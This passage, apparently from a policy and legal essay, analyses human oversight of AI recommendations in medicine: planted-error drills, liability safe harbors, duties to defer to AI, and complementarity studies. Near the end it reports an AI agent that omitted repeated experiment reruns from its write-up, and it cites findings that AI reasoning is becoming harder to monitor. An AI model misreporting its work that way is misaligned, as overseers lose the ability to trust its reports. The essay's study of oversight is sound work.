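A rate of one drill per thousand emails is safe but slow. A doctor who answers 50 emails a day would face one drill every 20 working days and need more than a year and a half to complete 20. More frequent drills would measure performance sooner, but they would waste more time and could make doctors anxious or too suspicious of good advice. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial with at least 150 medical students to see whether drills reduce overreliance, but report no results.

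Reviewers will also try to recognize the planted errors. If the errors look artificial, people can learn to spot them without getting better at finding real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that the AI really made and people later corrected, which look natural but are limited in number. Reviewers could still warn each other about a planted case. Hunter and colleagues add that some people may avoid the drills by switching to an AI tool their employer doesn't monitor.

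### Scores over many decisions

A careful overseer who catches half of all errors will miss half of the planted ones, so punishing a single miss would be unfair. An employer can learn much more from a series of planted errors. Suppose an overseer makes 2,000 decisions and 20 contain planted errors. Someone who approves everything catches none, while a careful overseer catches ten on average. If the errors are equally difficult, a careful overseer will catch three or fewer in only about one of every 800 such series. The employer could investigate anyone who catches so few with little risk of accusing a careful person.

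Natural errors would be much less informative. At an error rate of 0.5%, the same 2,000 decisions contain about ten errors. An overseer who just ticks boxes would let all ten through, while a careful one would let through about five. Chance alone typically moves these counts by two or three. The employer would also have to find the errors first.

The forecasting tournament gives some support for scoring people on accuracy, but to do this a hospital may have to pay for second readings or wait months to find out whether a scan was normal.

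The score has to count wrongful overrides as well as catches. Overseers may also try to avoid difficult cases, so the employer should assign cases at random or adjust scores for difficulty. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning also applies to planted errors. If every planted error is a missed bleed, radiologists will look harder for bleeds and may look less carefully for tumors. Varying the errors helps, but it still leaves out the kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of.

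### Protection that a patient can rebut

A rebuttable safe harbor, unlike a conclusive one, stops protecting Holt if the patient can show that he didn't look. Suppose the safe harbor removes 90% of liability, and patients rebut it in half of the cases involving an empty review but never against a careful overseer. At an error rate of 10%, careful review avoids 500 in liability on average, compared with 50 under the conclusive safe harbor.

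A rebuttable safe harbor gives overseers the same incentive as full liability, but careful overseers pay much less under it. One who reviews carefully and still misses half the errors expects to pay 500 per case under full liability and only 50 under the safe harbor. This is a good argument for rebuttable protection while AI systems still make frequent mistakes. It doesn't solve the problem of rare errors, because nobody tries to rebut the protection until a mistake has caused harm. At an error rate of 0.5%, careful review saves the overseer only 25 per case, half of what the review costs.

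Rebuttable protection leads to more lawsuits, and some careful overseers will lose because they can't prove what they did. It also works only if patients can get evidence that the overseer didn't write. If the only evidence is an AI-drafted rationale, patients will almost never rebut the protection, which makes it conclusive in practice. Logs of what the overseer viewed are better evidence, though they are easy to pad.

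The results of planted errors would be better still. A patient who could show that Holt had caught none of the last 20 would have a strong case that he wasn't looking, even if his file was perfect. But a hospital that expects patients to use these results in court has a good reason not to collect them. Lawmakers could therefore offer the safe harbor only to hospitals that test their overseers and keep the scores. Hospitals would then be tempted to plant errors that nobody could miss, so a regulator or another outside body would have to choose the errors.

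## What happens to these standards when the AI judges better than its overseer?

As an AI improves, an overseer has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake. The overseer in the first worked example catches half of the AI's errors (*s* = 50%) and wrongly rejects 3% of its correct recommendations (*f* = 3%). When the AI was wrong 10% of the time, this review cut errors from 100 to 77 per 1,000 recommendations. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time, it makes 20 errors per 1,000, and the overseer catches 10 of them. But the overseer also rejects about 29 of the 980 correct recommendations, so about 39 decisions are wrong after review, compared with 20 without review.

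The overseer is as skilled and conscientious as before, but at a catch rate of 50%, review now helps only if the false override rate is below about 1%. Even an overseer who caught all 20 errors but still rejected 3% of the correct recommendations would make 29 wrong decisions.

An equally perceptive overseer can do better by overriding less. If they reject only the recommendations that look most clearly wrong, their catch rate might fall to 16% and their false override rate to 0.2%, which is the same sensitivity (*d′* of about 1.9) with a stricter threshold. That leaves about 19 errors, which is close to the best someone with this skill can do. A hospital would therefore be paying for 1,000 reviews to prevent roughly one error.

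These figures give every error the same weight. If a missed bleed does 50 times as much harm as a needless second look at a scan, catching 10 bleeds prevents far more harm than 29 needless looks cause. Review can therefore remain useful after it stops reducing the number of errors, but only where the AI's mistakes are much worse than the overseer's.

### What experiments found when people worked with AI

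*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. When people working alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

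One of these experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

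Most of those systems were older than today's generative AI, but newer studies show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). The exact figures are less certain than the direction, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

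These averages don't show how many of the AI's errors people caught. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and took the majority view of three people on each. Without help, these groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each, this fell to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), because they did better on the items Sonnet got right. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that people had become much worse at correcting the AI.

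Sonnet was right only 65.3% of the time on these items, since Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for models. Always picking the correct answer when either Sonnet or the unaided group had it would have raised accuracy to 78%. But nobody knows in advance which source to pick, and the selection methods they tested did slightly worse on average than relying on the better source alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had a similar problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items in that study, and combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

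A more accurate AI may also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarizes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from several people and several AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because people and models made different mistakes. But pooling diagnoses differs from having one person approve or reject the AI's answer, and it requires several diagnoses of every patient, which few hospitals could afford for routine cases.

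The size of an override may also matter. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a 2009 analysis of demand forecasts at four companies, in which small human adjustments to a computer's forecast tended to reduce its accuracy and large ones tended to improve it. Perhaps people make large changes only when they have important information that the computer's forecast doesn't include, such as a coming promotion.

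### How each standard goes wrong

If a patient sues over one of the 29 wrongful overrides, the overseer can show that they read the file, considered the AI's advice and wrote down a sincere reason for rejecting it. A safe harbor for documented deliberation would protect that overseer. Dr. Holt, who approves everything, would make about half as many errors but have a weaker defense. A process-based standard that treats independence from the AI as a sign of care therefore protects the conduct that does more harm.

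A better process-based standard would judge whether the overseer had a sensible policy for deciding when to override. This is the strategy-graded reliance that Fok and Weld recommend. To meet this standard, overseers need to know how often their overrides are right. Most have no way of finding out, though a hospital that plants errors in the AI's recommendations could tell them.

An outcome-based standard gives overseers a strong reason to approve everything. The overseer who reviews carefully answers for 39 errors, compared with 20 for the one who approves everything. Even the highly selective overseer avoids only about one error per 1,000 cases. If each error carries 10,000 in liability, as in the earlier incentive model, careful review saves the selective overseer about 10 per case but costs 50.

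Always approving is a reasonable policy while the AI's error rate stays at 2%. If the hospital bought a new scanner that produced slightly different images, and the rate rose to 10%, review would help again, but overseers who had stopped checking would be unlikely to notice. Outcome-based liability would eventually give them a reason to resume, but only after some patients had been harmed.

### Could the law require people to follow the AI?

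*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that once machine learning diagnoses better than doctors, existing malpractice law will make it the standard of care, and warns that this could lead to diagnosis by machines alone. Learned Hand's negligence formula explains why: following the AI's advice places almost no burden on a doctor, while rejecting it may injure the patient. In the worked example, the overseer rejects 39 recommendations, 29 of them wrongly, so a court that knew these figures could reasonably call a typical override careless.

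This would be a stronger duty than the one Helleringer and Möslein expect for company directors, who would have to consult AI but could still disagree with it. The stronger duty could develop without new legislation. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), law professor Sara Gerke says jurors may come to see following an AI as the reasonable choice, even when its advice departs from traditional practice. For now, she thinks the safest use of AI is to confirm a doctor's judgment.

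Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that legal responsibility should depend on whether institutions have validated the system and whether it is explainable, not just on good statistics. She warns that a better average can hide systematic harm to minority groups. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time overall but 12% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of patients. The overseer in the worked example would reduce that group's errors from 120 to about 86 per 1,000. A duty to follow the AI would therefore harm these patients while improving the hospital's overall results.

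There are four other common objections to a duty to defer:

- **Accountability.** Someone should answer for a decision that harms a patient, and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability. Froomkin and colleagues would change the standard of care to keep physicians meaningfully involved. But a doctor who has to sign whatever the AI recommends is accountable only on paper. The hospital that chose the system could answer for it instead.
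- **Value choices.** Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that ethical judgments and life choices have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. An AI may predict better than a doctor how long a patient will live after an operation, but this doesn't settle whether the patient should accept more pain for an extra year. This objection limits the duty to questions of fact.
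- **Loss of skill.** People who always defer get no practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), which is that the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. A hospital could have radiologists read 5% of scans without the AI. If they are wrong 5% of the time alone and the AI 2%, this practice would add 1.5 errors per 1,000 scans.
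- **Shared errors.** Doctors who think for themselves make different mistakes, so a second doctor can often correct the first. If both have to follow the same model, a second opinion repeats the first one. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organizations using the same system share its weaknesses, which can turn one flaw into a widespread failure.

The objection about shared errors is the hardest to answer because it applies even if the AI is better than every individual doctor. But it is an argument for keeping some independent judgment in the system as a whole, not for letting individual doctors override the AI case by case.

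### Where human checks keep their value

A system that is very accurate on average can still be unreliable on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in sets of four similar versions, and the same five models answered all four versions correctly on each of four tries in an average of 86% of the sets.

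People weren't more accurate than the models overall, but they made different mistakes. Individuals correctly answered about 91% of the final-test questions they were given, and Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that models tended to get wrong. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, while the models did the reverse. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. A person who checks what is in a picture may therefore add more than one who checks the AI's arithmetic.

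However, an overseer would struggle to learn exactly when to step in, because the models' failures followed no simple rule, unlike a camera's failures in snow. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a set, it usually failed on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time.

AI systems can also give a misleading account of their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two AI agents to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. The better agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments, so lucky results could make a useless method look better, and one agent left the reruns out of its write-up. Researchers found this only by checking the work itself, so an overseer who read only the write-ups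 could easily have approved them. Newer models scored higher, but they had probably seen the human method during training.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the reasoning AI systems write out is becoming a less dependable basis for overseeing them.

A person can still check a more capable AI if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze, which may take a long time to solve, though anyone can see whether a path the AI has drawn crosses a wall. They reviewed 29 tests of AI explanations. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The other 24 showed no clear sign of this benefit. A rule that requires human review could therefore also require AI developers to supply something people can check, such as the source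 of a quoted fact. Predictions such as whether a borrower will repay can't be checked this way in advance.

### What could replace case-by-case deliberation

If reviewing every case no longer helps, people could oversee the system as a whole and keep only certain decisions for themselves. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Alternative | When results become known | Who could tell if it had become a formality |
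| --- | --- | --- |
| Validating the system before use | Immediately, if past cases have known answers | An outside tester with cases the developer has never seen |
| Monitoring results in aggregate | Often within days for a missed bleed, but after years for a loan | A regulator that collects the outcomes itself |
| Second opinions from independent models | Immediately when the models disagree, but much later when they share an error | Anyone who can run both models on cases with known answers |
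| Human decisions on goals and irreversible steps | Too late to undo an irreversible step, and perhaps never for a choice of goals | The people affected by a choice of goals, if the reasons are public; hardly anyone for rare irreversible steps |

Validation works best for narrow tasks with many past cases. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 0.5%, a tester needs about 600 cases without a single error. A random sample would need about 30,000 patients to include 600 from a group that makes up 2% of patients, so the tester should seek out patients from that group. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing can't cover everything an AI agent might do, because agents are meant to choose their own steps and nobody can list all the possible sequences. Updating a system can also invalidate earlier test results.

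Monitoring can catch some problems that validation misses. At an error rate of 2%, 10,000 scans typically contain about 200 errors, give or take about 14 by chance. If an update raises the rate to 3%, the count rises to about 300, too large an increase to attribute to chance. A hospital that reads 50 scans a day would need 200 days to collect 10,000, but forty such hospitals sharing their results would need only five. Aggregate results are also a fairer basis for an outcome-based standard than a single case, and they let the hospital, rather than one radiologist, answer for the system.

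Somebody still has to find out which decisions were wrong. A lender could learn which rejections were mistakes only by lending to a few rejected applicants at random. When results take years, the company may have already replaced the model by the time they arrive.

Second opinions from other models are fast and cheap, but the models' errors may not be independent. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors always occur together. The score was 0.60 between two AI models and 0.41 between people and a model. Kelly and colleagues also found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same version of a question.

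Even so, people can use disagreement between models to choose which cases to review. Suppose two models are each wrong 2% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors coincide as strongly as in Shi and colleagues' study. Out of 1,000 cases, both are wrong on about 12, and they disagree on about 16. A person reviews only those 16 cases, half of which the main model gets wrong. If the overseer in the worked example is as accurate on these cases as on others, about 16 errors remain across all 1,000 cases, compared with 20 without review and 39 if the overseer reviews everything. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so the real benefit may be smaller. The 12 shared errors also go unreviewed, and the agreement between the models could make those answers look safer than they are.

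People have the strongest claim to the task of choosing goals. Someone has to decide, for example, how many needless scans are acceptable to catch one more bleed, and the AI can then apply that decision to each patient. *AutoAnalysis* offers some indirect support for this division of work, because people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, though the studies also differed in other ways. A process-based standard suits choices about goals better than an outcome-based one, because no later event proves those choices right or wrong. A court or regulator could ask whom the hospital consulted, which alternatives it considered and whether it published its reasons.

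Irreversible steps, such as deleting the only copy of a patient's records, can be plainly wrong, so human approval makes sense if the potential harm is large enough to outweigh many needless delays. But if a person reviews only ten such steps a year, the organization has too few cases to measure how often they catch errors, even if it plants some. If it labels too many steps irreversible, approval fatigue will set in. It helps if refusing approval only pauses the step while someone investigates. A false alarm then causes only a delay, so the overseer can act on a doubt too weak to justify overruling the AI.
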